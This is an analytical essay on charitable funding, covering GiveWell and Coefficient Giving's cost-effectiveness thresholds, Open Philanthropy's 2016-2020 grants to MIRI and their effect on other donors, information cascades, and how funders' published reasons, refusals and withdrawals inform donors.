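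A small donor's dollar still adds to what GiveWell funds, because GiveWell's spending isn't fixed. According to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell sets a minimum level of cost-effectiveness at which it expects to be able to fund everything that qualifies. When it expects more money, it lowers the minimum. Earlier in 2026 it lowered it from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, which it thought might allow about $90 million of grants it wouldn't otherwise have made. A small donor's dollar pays for something near the minimum, so it now does about a quarter less good than it did at 8 times. Most of GiveWell's grants are well above the minimum, but they would go ahead without that dollar.

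The small donor's dollar could also displace some of Coefficient's. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says that Coefficient Giving tries to keep its minimum equal to GiveWell's, since otherwise it could do more good by moving money to whichever has the higher one. Coefficient used the same reasoning in December 2025 to set the original $175 million. This amounts to a fourth rule for sharing a budget, under which Coefficient should respond to outside gifts by moving some of its money elsewhere, because those gifts lower the value of GiveWell's next grant.

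How much Coefficient should move depends on how fast returns fall in each place. Coefficient thinks they fall more slowly at GiveWell than in its own global health work. If they fall a quarter as fast, then when an outside donor gives GiveWell $1, Coefficient should move 20 cents of its GiveWell funding to its own programs, so only 20% of the gift is displaced. GiveWell ends up with 80 cents more and Coefficient's programs with 20 cents more. The two remain in balance because returns fall four times as fast in Coefficient's programs.

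The displaced money still has value. Coefficient estimates that its new minimum is equivalent to about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, compared with 6 at GiveWell. With 20% displacement, the outside dollar is worth 5.7 times the benchmark (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4.5), and with complete displacement it would still be worth 4.5. For the small donor, the drop from 8 to 6 matters more than displacement does.

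These figures assume that GiveWell can find enough good grants. It has expanded its research staff from 38 to 79 in two years, but money could still arrive faster than its staff can investigate grants. The small donor's $1,000 might then go unspent until 2027 or later. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving expects a big question to be whether there are enough concrete plans to fund and enough leaders ready to carry them out.

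Coefficient argues that donors should give now anyway, to help GiveWell and its grantees grow before much larger sums arrive. It accepts that some donors will move their money elsewhere and calls some of that reaction "perfectly rational". In July it described the $1 billion as a one-off surge and warned that the future money it was counting on might never appear. Its later commitments run through 2028, so GiveWell's other donors will face the same question for at least two more years.

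The best choice probably depends on how much a donor has to give. Someone with $1,000 can't easily find and check a charity that both GiveWell and Coefficient have missed, and GiveWell is a good option even at 6 times the benchmark. Someone with $5 million could pay for several new charities to run trials and build a record, which would give GiveWell more charities to choose from when the larger sums arrive.

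## Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, 2016 to 2020

Funders rarely explain the size of their grants, so other donors usually have to guess what a partial grant means. The best-documented exception in AI safety is Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant of $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI worked mainly on Agent Foundations, a research agenda that uses mathematics to study how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. MIRI hoped this work would make advanced AI easier to control.

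### The review

Few people were clearly qualified to judge MIRI's research, because much of it didn't belong to any academic field. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and received four papers and one unpublished result. MIRI favored results by newer staff at the request of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether one more hire would do valuable work.

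Four technical advisors, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, reviewed the papers, with two advisors reading each one. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The unpublished result was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. MIRI wanted to keep it confidential at the time, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy program officer, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

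Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one paper on theorem-proving software impressed its reviewer. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that Agent Foundations had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. It called its view of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative". Christiano, who had thought about these problems longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic.

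Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, had told Open Philanthropy there was only an 8% chance that the external reviewers would think one of the papers was good on its own. He wrote afterwards that the paper mattered mainly as a step toward logical induction, and regretted not explaining this better.

### Why $500,000

MIRI was spending about $2 million a year. A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have let it hire four to six more full-time researchers and stop worrying about fundraising. Open Philanthropy decided against the grant because it had doubts about the research.

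Open Philanthropy still had several reasons to give MIRI something. Its assessment of MIRI could be wrong, and other funders seemed unlikely to support such unusual work. MIRI had also drawn attention to the problem of giving AI systems the right goals when almost nobody else was writing about it. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's staff deserved some payment for the large amount of time they had put into the review.

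Open Philanthropy wrote that it could make a case for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and that it chose the figure that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". In its view, $500,000 showed that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it enough to meet all of its needs. It expected to give similar amounts to some of the stronger academic groups in the field. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* added that a larger grant might have looked like a stronger endorsement than Open Philanthropy intended, particularly because it had made few other AI safety grants by then.

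A funder that chooses the size of a grant to send a signal may not give the most useful amount. Open Philanthropy also published a long, frank account of its reservations, so in principle it could have given $1 million and relied on the same published criticisms to tell readers what it thought. But readers might have doubted its "strong reservations" if it had given $1.5 million a year. The amount could also inform people who never read the account, but they could easily have mistaken it for high praise, because the grant was the largest MIRI had ever received.

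Unlike the donors in the earlier partial-grant example, MIRI's donors could read why Open Philanthropy had not given more, and the reason was an unfavorable judgment of MIRI's research.

### The autumn fundraiser

MIRI expected to receive $1.6–2 million from other donors in 2016, so the grant should have raised its income to $2.1–2.5 million. According to Soares, Open Philanthropy partly wanted to see what MIRI would achieve with the extra $500,000, a test that would fail if other donors cut back. When it announced the grant, MIRI (2016) told supporters that its growth plans assumed they would keep giving as they had in 2015.

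In the same year, MIRI replaced its summer and winter fundraisers with a single one, which ran from September 16 to October 31 and had a basic target of $750,000 (MIRI 2016). Four days before the end, it had raised about $384,000. Soares estimated that this was 35% to 60% of what MIRI would have expected from past fundraisers. By then, donors other than Open Philanthropy had given about $1.02 million that year.

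According to MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), a late rush of donations brought the fundraiser to $589,316, still leaving a gap of about $160,000. Donors filled the gap by December 22. They gave about $430,000 that month, more than in December 2014 or December 2015, when MIRI was running winter fundraisers.

MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) reports income of $2,285,200 for the year. Excluding Open Philanthropy's grant, MIRI raised $1.79 million, which was in the middle of the range it had expected and 13% more than it raised in 2015. But that $1.79 million includes $300,000 from Blake Borgeson, who gave before MIRI announced the grant. The other donors together gave slightly less than MIRI's total for 2015.

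MIRI's forecast allows a rough estimate of crowding out. If other donors would have given $2 million without the grant, it crowded out about $215,000, or 43% of its value. If they would have given only $1.6 million, it crowded in about $185,000, or 37%. Complete crowding out would have reduced their gifts to between $1.1 million and $1.5 million. Their actual gifts were higher, so crowding out was incomplete unless MIRI's forecast was much too low.

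### What donors might have been thinking

In late October, before anyone knew that the year would end well, a longtime critic named Gregory Lewis commented on MIRI's fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. He argued that the review made it hard to justify a budget of $2 million. Soares replied with the disappointing figures. He worried that donors might be giving less because they expected Open Philanthropy to "handle MIRI's funding on their own", or because they thought it wanted like-minded donors to scale back.

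Lewis suggested that donors might be holding back in the hope of giving last, in which case late October was too early to judge. But Lewis also thought the review could have contributed. Enthusiastic donors may have lost interest after reading it and turned to other AI safety groups. Or they may have taken it as an argument against further growth, and cut their gifts by enough to keep MIRI's income at its previous level.

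At the time, the figures fitted well with the idea that donors wanted to stop MIRI growing. The $500,000 grant and $1.02 million from other donors came to $1.52 million, close to the $1.58 million MIRI had raised in 2015. Two months later, MIRI's income had risen to $2.29 million, which no longer fitted that idea.

In November, MIRI's best guess was that more donors than expected were waiting until the end of the year to give. Its records gave this some support, because the late money seemed to come from existing donors who had delayed, not from new ones. Measured in dollars, MIRI kept 89% of its support from 2015 donors. However, it had also warned during the fundraiser that a few regular donors were giving less than usual, without saying why.

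### What Open Philanthropy's staff advised

In December, Open Philanthropy published its staff's personal suggestions for individual donors. Dewey and Nick Beckstead, who had investigated the grant, both suggested MIRI. Their advice may have contributed to the recovery in donations that month, so the recovery doesn't prove that donors had only been waiting.

Dewey wanted individual donors to make their own judgments and advised against "interpreting Open Phil's funding as decisive evidence". Dewey said the size of the grant was "fairly arbitrary". Beckstead preferred MIRI to any other AI safety group that individuals might support, partly because there were at least a couple of promising researchers MIRI couldn't afford to try out. Beckstead also said that Christiano and another trusted adviser, Carl Shulman, thought the grant should have been larger. Other people Beckstead trusted were much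 less enthusiastic about MIRI, and Beckstead expected them to be less vocal in public.

The $500,000 grant therefore reflected widely differing views. A donor who treated it as one confident opinion might have given MIRI less than the two investigators would have advised.

MIRI thought that public recommendations, including some from people outside Open Philanthropy, may have persuaded some of the December donors. If the review discouraged donors in September and the recommendations persuaded them to give in December, the pattern of donations would look much the same as if they had simply waited until the end of the year.

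### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Who would hold back | What would change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the end of the year | Donors who usually give in December | Nothing, since they were going to give anyway |
| Expecting Open Philanthropy to pay | Donors who think highly of MIRI and watch its funding gap | A believable promise that Open Philanthropy would give no more |
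| Persuaded by the critical review | Donors who had read the review or heard about it | Better evidence about the research |

MIRI could have tested whether donors were waiting by checking if those who gave late in 2016 had also given late in earlier years. It could have surveyed the other donors about what they had read, whether it changed their opinion of the research, and how much they expected Open Philanthropy to give. It could also have looked at where else they donated. A donor who moved from MIRI to another group doing similar theoretical work probably still believed in the approach, while one who moved to a machine learning lab may not have.

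An experiment would be more convincing. MIRI could have written to some past donors about the grant alone, to others about the grant and the criticisms, and to the rest about neither. Comparing donations from the first and third groups would show the combined effect of crowding out and the grant's value as a signal. Comparing the first and second would show the effect of the criticisms. But MIRI's larger donors probably followed the same public discussions, so it would have been hard to find enough who didn't already know.

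The events of 2016 can't show how the grant affected other donations as well as an experiment could. The grant, the review and the new fundraising schedule all came within a few weeks of each other, so any of them could explain a change that autumn. MIRI also relied on a few large donors, such as Borgeson, whose gift was 60% as large as the $500,000 grant. Their decisions could easily hide the grant's effect.

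### The larger grants

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, although it had said it would probably renew the previous grant at the same level. A machine learning researcher whom it considered outstanding had reviewed logical induction very favorably. Open Philanthropy was still skeptical of MIRI's research because of most of its advisors' opinions and arguments, but it now thought there was a much stronger case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. Lewis lost a $1,000 bet with Shulman that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favorable than the last, and the money went to MIRI.

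Another reason Open Philanthropy gave for the increase was that it had made several more AI safety grants since 2016, so it worried less that a larger one would "signal an outsized endorsement". A grant looks like a stronger recommendation when the funder has made few others in the field. MIRI may therefore have received less in 2016 partly because Open Philanthropy was new to the field, a reason unrelated to MIRI's research.

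Open Philanthropy now aimed to pay about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could use each year, and that the increase depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy would also consider giving more if other donors did too.

The grant seemed to have a very large effect on MIRI's fundraising. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reports that a fundraiser begun within weeks of the announcement brought in $2.5 million, twice its highest target. The table combines the figures for 2015 and 2016 with those in MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) and *2018 in review* (2019).

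| Year | Open Philanthropy ($ million) | All other donors ($ million) | Raised in fundraisers ($ million) | Open Philanthropy's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 1.58 | 0.96 | 0% |
| 2016 | 0.50 | 1.79 | 0.59 | 22% |
| 2017 | 1.25 | 4.60 | 2.50 | 21% |
| 2018 | 1.40 | 3.7 | 0.95 | 27% |

Most of the jump in 2017 came from a boom in cryptocurrency, and gifts of cryptocurrency made up about 42% of MIRI's income that year. Excluding those gifts, other donors gave about $2.15 million in 2017 and $2.5 million in 2018, compared with at most $1.79 million in 2016. This steady rise is consistent with crowding in. But logical induction may have impressed other donors as much as it did Open Philanthropy's reviewer, and the same donors might have given more without any grant. The totals also depend on unusual gifts and offers. In 2018, one anonymous investor gave $1.02 million, and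 MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) attributes about 37% of the fundraiser's total to matching money.

In February 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI another grant, which eventually came to $2.65 million over two years. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. That December, MIRI's fundraiser raised $601,120 against a goal of $1 million.

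MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists eight possible reasons for the shortfall, and Open Philanthropy isn't among them. One reason is that donors may have thought another dollar would do less good because MIRI's budget was much larger. Open Philanthropy's money had helped that budget grow, so this could be a form of crowding out. Another is that MIRI no longer published most of its research, and several donors said they disagreed with this policy or couldn't judge the work without seeing it. At least some of MIRI's donors didn't find Open Philanthropy's support a good enough substitute for seeing the research, although in theory donors who can't judge a project themselves should rely more on an informed lead donor.

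The same committee settled on the largest grant in 2020, $7.7 million over two years. With the money still due from 2019, this came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021, according to MIRI (2020). Open Philanthropy usually tried not to exceed half of a grantee's budget, so that the grantee wouldn't depend on it too heavily. Other donors had to supply about $2.9 million a year. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave $300,000, half of what MIRI had predicted, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $100,000.

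Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists its part of the $7.7 million as $6.24 million. The other $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, through a new partnership with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, and other funders covered his share.

Open Philanthropy's yearly support for MIRI grew almost ninefold between 2016 and 2020. Yet in both 2019 and 2020, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as it had before. MIRI's budget had more than tripled, and a committee now set the grant sizes, so donors who looked only at the grants could easily have overestimated how much Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI had improved.

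### MIRI's funding in 2025 and 2026

Generous support in 2020 and 2021 allowed MIRI to go six years without a fundraiser. It planned one for 2024 but dropped the plan because it had just over two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024). Since about 2022 it has focused on warning the public and policymakers about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and it now does only a little technical research. Opinions of its research in 2016 are therefore of little use in judging its current work.

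When MIRI held its next fundraiser in 2025, it didn't know how many of its past funders would support its new strategy (MIRI, 2025). It expected to end the year with $10 million in reserves and wanted another $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million from other donors, and would pay only as much as they gave. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, for a total of $3.4 million with the match.

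Donors gave 71% of that $1.8 million on or after December 25, and in 2025 there was no new Open Philanthropy grant or review to explain the delay. This makes it more plausible that many of the 2016 donors were also just waiting. However, the 2025 donors had a clear deadline, because the fundraiser and the match both ended on December 31.

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the $6 million goal. If this donor would have filled a gap of any size, the smaller gifts in December mostly reduced what the donor had to pay, though the small donors couldn't have known this when they gave.

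Soon afterwards, Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than five times as much as the 350 donors combined. Together, these gifts and the fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. MIRI thanked Moskovitz personally but didn't mention Coefficient Giving, so other donors can't tell from the announcement whether Coefficient's staff had assessed MIRI again.

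## Written reasons, refusals and withdrawals

In 2016, Open Philanthropy published a long explanation of why it had given MIRI $500,000 and not more, which MIRI's other donors could read. Without such an explanation, donors may simply copy a grant. Later donors then see several grants but still have no explanation to examine.

### How donors come to copy each other

In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and stop acting on what they know themselves. Two papers introduced the idea in 1992, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory. A few donors are enough to illustrate its simplest model.

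Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or poor. Each donor checks it privately and gets the right answer 70% of the time. The donors decide in turn whether to give, and each sees what earlier donors did but not what they found.

1. Ana gives if her check is favorable.
2. Ben sees that Ana gave, so he knows her check was favorable. If his own is too, he gives. If it isn't, the two checks cancel out and he tosses a coin.
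3. Cleo sees two gifts. She knows that Ana's check was favorable and that Ben's probably was. Even if her own is unfavorable, there is still a 57% chance that the project is good, so she gives.
4. Dev realizes that Cleo would have given whatever she found. He learns nothing from her gift, which leaves him in the same position as she was, and he gives too.

Everyone after Dev does the same. A project with a hundred donors looks much better supported than one with two, but each has a 75% chance of being good. If the first two donors refuse, nobody ever gives, and this happens to about 20% of good projects.

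| How donors decide | How often they end up right |
|---|---|
| Each relies on their own check | 70% |
| Many donors in turn see each other's choices | 75% |
| Three donors share their findings and follow the majority | 78% |
| Eleven donors share their findings and follow the majority | 92% |

Three donors who talk to each other therefore do better than a thousand who only watch.

A well-informed leader can make donors' decisions less accurate. Suppose everybody knows that Ana is a slightly better judge than the rest and is right 71% of the time. Ben now trusts her check more than his own and copies her, as does everyone after him. The donors all depend on a single check, so they are right 71% of the time instead of 75%. In this example, having a known expert go first helps only if the expert is right more than about 75% of the time. A dominant funder with its own staff may well be that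 good, but AI safety has few clear results to test its record against.

Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old remedy. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in order from most junior to most senior. A dominant funder could similarly ask other donors what they think of a project before announcing its own decision.

Cascades break easily because little evidence supports them. If someone published one unfavorable check after the hundredth gift, the chance that the project is good would drop from 75% to 57%. The next donor whose own check was unfavorable would then refuse.

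Banerjee's version is more like picking the best of many projects. Some people have a tip and others have none, and a tip is either exactly right or worthless. Nobody gains by coming close, so people repeat an earlier choice exactly. Real donors also choose how much to give, so others can learn more from a gift than from a yes or no. This makes cascades less damaging but doesn't always prevent them.

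### What a write-up adds

Suppose Ana publishes a write-up explaining why she made her grant, and another donor has heard that the lab's best researcher is about to leave. If the write-up discusses the departure, the donor knows that Ana has already taken it into account. If it doesn't, Ana may have missed it, and the donor has a good reason to disagree with her. Without the write-up, the donor can't tell whether Ana knew, and will probably assume that she did because she is the expert.

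Donors can also use a write-up to separate the judgments they share from those they don't. A funder might support a lab partly because it has excellent managers and partly because the funder expects very powerful AI within three years. If the write-up gives both reasons, a donor who expects it to take fifteen years can accept the first and reject the second, which they couldn't do from the grant alone.

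Few readers check a write-up thoroughly. In an early post on the difficulties of transparency, Open Philanthropy doubted that any of its readers checked most of its claims. Some looked into the occasional claim they found unlikely, and others relied on those readers' opinions. A write-up can still stop a cascade even if only a few people examine it, as long as they tell others what they find.

A recommendation without reasons might have the opposite effect. In *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning*, Çelen, Kariv and Schotter (2010) gave each of eight participants a random number between −10 and 10. The participants took turns predicting whether the eight numbers would add up to more or less than zero. Some saw only the previous person's choice, and others saw only that person's advice about what to choose. The choice and the advice were equally informative in theory, but participants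 followed advice much more readily than they copied choices, and did better as a result.

The advice in this experiment was a single letter, so donors may give more weight to "we recommend this lab" than to a grant, even if the funder gives no reasons. They should be more careful than the participants were, because advisers in the experiment earned an extra dollar if the next person was right, while a funder that wants others to share its costs has a motive to exaggerate.

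### Why Open Philanthropy wrote less

Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy generally published an in-depth write-up of each grant, including its hopes and reservations. It made exceptions to save staff time, or when a grantee was uncomfortable with what Open Philanthropy wanted to share.

According to the early post on transparency, Open Philanthropy couldn't write frankly about its own results without writing about other organizations. It let grantees comment on drafts, and sometimes spent weeks or months negotiating the wording. It was reluctant to publish anything that made a grantee highly uncomfortable. Charities being considered for a recommendation could often withdraw, and some did after seeing a draft.

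These rules probably made the write-ups less candid as well as slower to produce. If a grantee can object to harsh wording, donors are likely to read a milder version. If organizations can withdraw after an unfavorable draft, the published write-ups will be more positive than the funder's opinions as a whole. But without these protections, good organizations might refuse to work with the funder.

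Open Philanthropy also benefited from the work, because staff sometimes found while negotiating with grantees that they had misunderstood something important. So it saw much of the time spent as a way of checking its own thinking.

In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016) announced that detailed write-ups would no longer be the default. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about why risks from AI deserved funding, and they still gave only a broad outline. General readers seldom sent useful criticism; most of it came from specialists, whom Open Philanthropy could consult privately. Karnofsky also worried that opponents of a policy group could use a write-up to anticipate its plans, that staff might face harassment, and that people would misread the reasoning.

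A change in procedure had also made write-ups more work to produce. Program officers used to write one document that both recommended a grant internally and explained it to the public. By 2016 they wrote only the internal version, and other staff wrote the public one. This saved the program officers time, but the public version no longer helped Open Philanthropy decide on grants.

| Period | What Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving, published |
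|---|---|
| Until September 2016 | In-depth write-ups of most grants |
| After September 2016 | Detailed write-ups of some grants, and basic facts about most others |
| By 2024 | Mostly short pages |
| Since mid-2025 | Database entries |

*Open Philanthropy's Our process for publishing grant pages* explains that communications staff drafted the short pages and the grant's investigator approved them. In February 2024, a forum post, *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy’s large grants*, examined the largest grant in each of 30 focus areas. The grants averaged $14.2 million, but 23 of the 30 write-ups had only one paragraph. For example, Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research $10.7 million in 2022, over twenty times what it gave MIRI in 2016, but published little more than a one-sentence description of the lab.

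Coefficient Giving no longer produces even the short pages it wrote for most grants until mid-2025, and each of its funds now has a database, according to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director wrote that its early "radical transparency didn't scale well" and that openness was no longer the centerpiece of its identity. Coefficient Giving is a little more generous in its guidance for grantees, where it tells them to expect basic information about each grant on its website, with a broad outline of the purpose and rationale.

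Karnofsky's main defense was that outsiders benefit most from understanding how a funder thinks, which the funder can explain without discussing every grant. This is reasonable for a new philanthropist learning how to give, but understanding a funder's thinking is less useful to someone deciding whether to support a particular lab. In the example, if Ben learns that Ana is a careful judge, he has more reason to copy her but is no better able to spot her mistakes.

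Other funders also keep their deliberations private, as Coefficient Giving does. The MacArthur Foundation weighs openness against keeping its grantees' trust and planning confidentially. But withholding reasons matters less in a field where MacArthur is one of many funders. If a dominant funder gives no reasons, most of the field's grants have no public explanation.

Coefficient could explain much more without going back to 2016-style write-ups. Its staff already write down their reasons for internal use. In two published sentences, they could tell donors whether the size of a grant reflected a cap on Coefficient's share or doubts about the work, and what the investigator was least sure about. Publishing parts of the grantee's application, as one forum commenter suggested, would take even less work, but donors would then read the grantee's case for the grant instead of the funder's.

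### What donors learn from a refusal

Coefficient's databases list grants but not refusals. Unless an applicant says it was turned down, other donors can only see that a group has no grant and guess why, since it may never have applied.

People often treat a refusal as a sign of poor quality. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite research in which patients turned down good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had done so. Employers similarly take a gap in a résumé to mean that other employers rejected the applicant.

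Donors could make the same mistake with a funder that considers only some kinds of work. The funder in the earlier example gave nothing to 10% of good projects and 50% of poor ones. A refusal therefore lowered the chance that a project was good from 50% to 17%. Now suppose that half of all projects are outside the funder's scope, so it refuses them whatever their quality, and judges the rest as before. Out of 100 good projects and 100 poor ones:

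- The funder refuses 50 good projects for scope and 5 on merit (10% of the other 50), which makes 55.
- It refuses 50 poor projects for scope and 25 on merit (50% of the other 50), which makes 75.

A refused project is therefore good 55 times out of 130, or 42% of the time. Donors who think every refusal is about merit will put the chance at only 17%.

The table applies this to the two donors with 12 each, who give less the more they doubt a project.

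| What the donors believe about the refusal | Chance they give the project of being good | Total they give |
|---|---|---|
| The funder judged the project on merit | 17% | 0.3 |
| Half of all projects are out of scope, but this one may not be | 42% | 2.0 |
| This project is out of scope | 50% | 2.7 |

A good project outside the funder's scope loses almost 90% of its support from other donors if they misunderstand the refusal. Telling donors that the funder's scope is limited restores most of that money. To restore the rest, the funder has to say which projects are out of scope.

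Donors should still give refusals some weight. Even if 90% of projects were out of scope, a refusal would lower the chance that a project was good, though only to 49%. If donors know that a project was in scope, they should take the refusal as seriously as before. A funder that publishes what is in scope therefore helps the applicants it never considered but hurts those it considered and rejected, because they can no longer say they were refused for being out of scope.

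### Good Ventures leaves some areas

A withdrawal may worry other donors more than a refusal, because a funder that has supported a group for years knows it well. *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024) announced on June 14 that Good Ventures would stop funding several areas of work and, by default, not enter new ones in the near term.

In its own statement, Good Ventures said the affected work made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It explained that each new area took a lot of its leaders' time and energy, and that they wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt "more bought in" on. It also wrote that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision, and that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work", referring to the grantees who would lose funding.

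Other donors should probably give the point about the staff the most weight. Any funder might reassure a grantee it is leaving, but Good Ventures was also telling donors that the people who had investigated these groups had not come to think worse of them. Merit had some bearing on the decision, since its leaders were less convinced of these areas than of others, but their doubts seem to have been about kinds of work and the costs of supporting them, not the performance of particular groups.

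Neither announcement listed the areas. Berger gave only one example. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore, as a possible new area, whether digital minds such as future AI systems could matter morally. Forum readers pieced together a longer list that included wild animals, farmed shrimp and other invertebrates. This list was hearsay, although some grantees later confirmed parts of it. One reader thought animal welfare was losing money to AI, and another explained that the farm animal budget wasn't changing and that some of the closed areas were on the AI side.

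The 5% figure is a share of Good Ventures' budget, and the same money could be a much larger share of a grantee's budget. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, reported that Good Ventures had supported much of its work over the previous 18 months, including studies of shrimp and farmed insects. Another funder promised to sustain the insect work through 2026, but Rethink Priorities' other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

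A closed area is attractive to donors who worry about displacement. Good Ventures has no money there to move elsewhere, so an outside dollar adds a full dollar to the area's funding. But donors can act on this only if they know which areas are closed, so several forum readers asked for a list. One also wanted to see the grants that Open Philanthropy's staff would have recommended without the new limits.

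Dustin Moskovitz replied to many of the comments. His replies now appear as anonymous because he later deleted his account, but people addressed him by name at the time. He declined to discuss specific decisions because he expected critics to use each new detail to start another argument. He described the attitude as "give an inch, fight a mile".

This is a real drawback for Moskovitz, while most of the benefits of a list go to other people. But a bare list of areas would have revealed little about his reasoning and would have spared grantees the suspicion that Good Ventures had dropped them for poor work.

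On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider some of this work. Good Ventures was open to recommendations on digital minds, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy, and a couple of smaller areas such as research on the long-term future. For the time being, it would judge the policy work and the smaller areas case by case. The announcement did not mention invertebrates or wild animals.

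The partial reopening makes refusals harder to interpret. While an area was closed, donors who knew this could ignore the lack of a Good Ventures grant. Now a group in a case-by-case area may have no grant because its work is weak, because Good Ventures dislikes that kind of project, or because nobody has looked at it yet. In the example, the chance that its work is good lies between 17% and 50%, and outsiders have no good way to narrow that range.

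### What a refusal means, according to the staff

In a forum post in late 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, tried to correct some of the guesses about why it refused funding. He wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of opportunities it came across, and that a refusal "says nothing about why we declined to fund them". It often considered a project good but thought another funder would suit it better, or had other priorities that quarter. He said most of the explanations he had heard from outsiders were wrong.

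Muehlhauser is the best available source on his own team's decisions, but outsiders can't check how often each reason applied. His point is also limited, because as long as some refusals are about merit, donors should think slightly less of a refused project than of one they know nothing about, even though they can't tell why the funder refused it.

He added that Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists. In the past year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had stopped funding. Being outside Good Ventures' scope therefore matters less, though he acknowledged that the other funders declined most of the recommendations.

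One commenter noted that Muehlhauser mentioned recommending right-of-center policy groups to "several funders" without saying whether Good Ventures was one of them. The commenter accepted that donors may refuse work that conflicts with their values, but argued that a funder this important should say which niches it won't support. Someone who cares about one of those niches might then decide to earn money and donate to it instead of working in it.

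Muehlhauser replied that Good Ventures had told the staff some time earlier that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He described the boundaries as "somewhat fuzzy" and said they might shift. He didn't think this should change what people did, because other donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions. In his experience, promising groups were scarcer than money, even though his team had been looking for them for years.

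Another commenter asked which kinds of advocacy Muehlhauser meant. The question matters because people who expect a refusal may never apply. If enough conservative founders wrongly believed that his team would fund nothing in the area, he would see few promising groups even if many founders could start one. His evidence about the shortage can't rule this out, because his team sees only the people who apply or whom it finds.

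### The dispute over chilling effects

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, made a version of this argument in his replies to Muehlhauser. He argued that the staff didn't know most of the people who could do good right-of-center work. He also thought that readers of Muehlhauser's original post would have wrongly concluded that Good Ventures had no objection to such work.

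The two also disagreed about how much the other donors mattered. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures provided at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, excluding money he thought other donors would have given anyway. Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for his own team. If all the money is counted, the estimate is too high for 2025, because about a fifth of what Coefficient Giving directed that year came from other donors.

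Habryka's wider criticism, made in the discussion of Berger's announcement, was that Good Ventures' new policy was closer to a blacklist of "various specific methods, associations or conclusions" than to a simple cut in the number of areas it worked on. He understood that Open Philanthropy could no longer recommend grants to Lightcone, even though Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still funded. He feared that researchers would avoid unpopular conclusions if they could lose their funding over them. He also suspected that public criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz made a grant less likely.

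Later, in a podcast interview, Habryka described how the effect could spread beyond the closed areas. He claimed that Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so they could only fund projects that were *obviously* safe for its reputation. If so, staff would reject borderline projects that Good Ventures might have accepted, and applicants would stay even further from the boundary because they couldn't tell where it was.

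Moskovitz objected to the idea that he was only protecting his reputation. He at first agreed with a comment by Habryka that mentioned both reputation and other burdens, but withdrew part of his reply when readers thought it was only about public relations. He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital". For example, supporting insects instead of chickens or pigs took effort to think through and defend, and he was still not convinced of it after considering it for a long time. He preferred to leave that work to somebody who felt strongly about insects.

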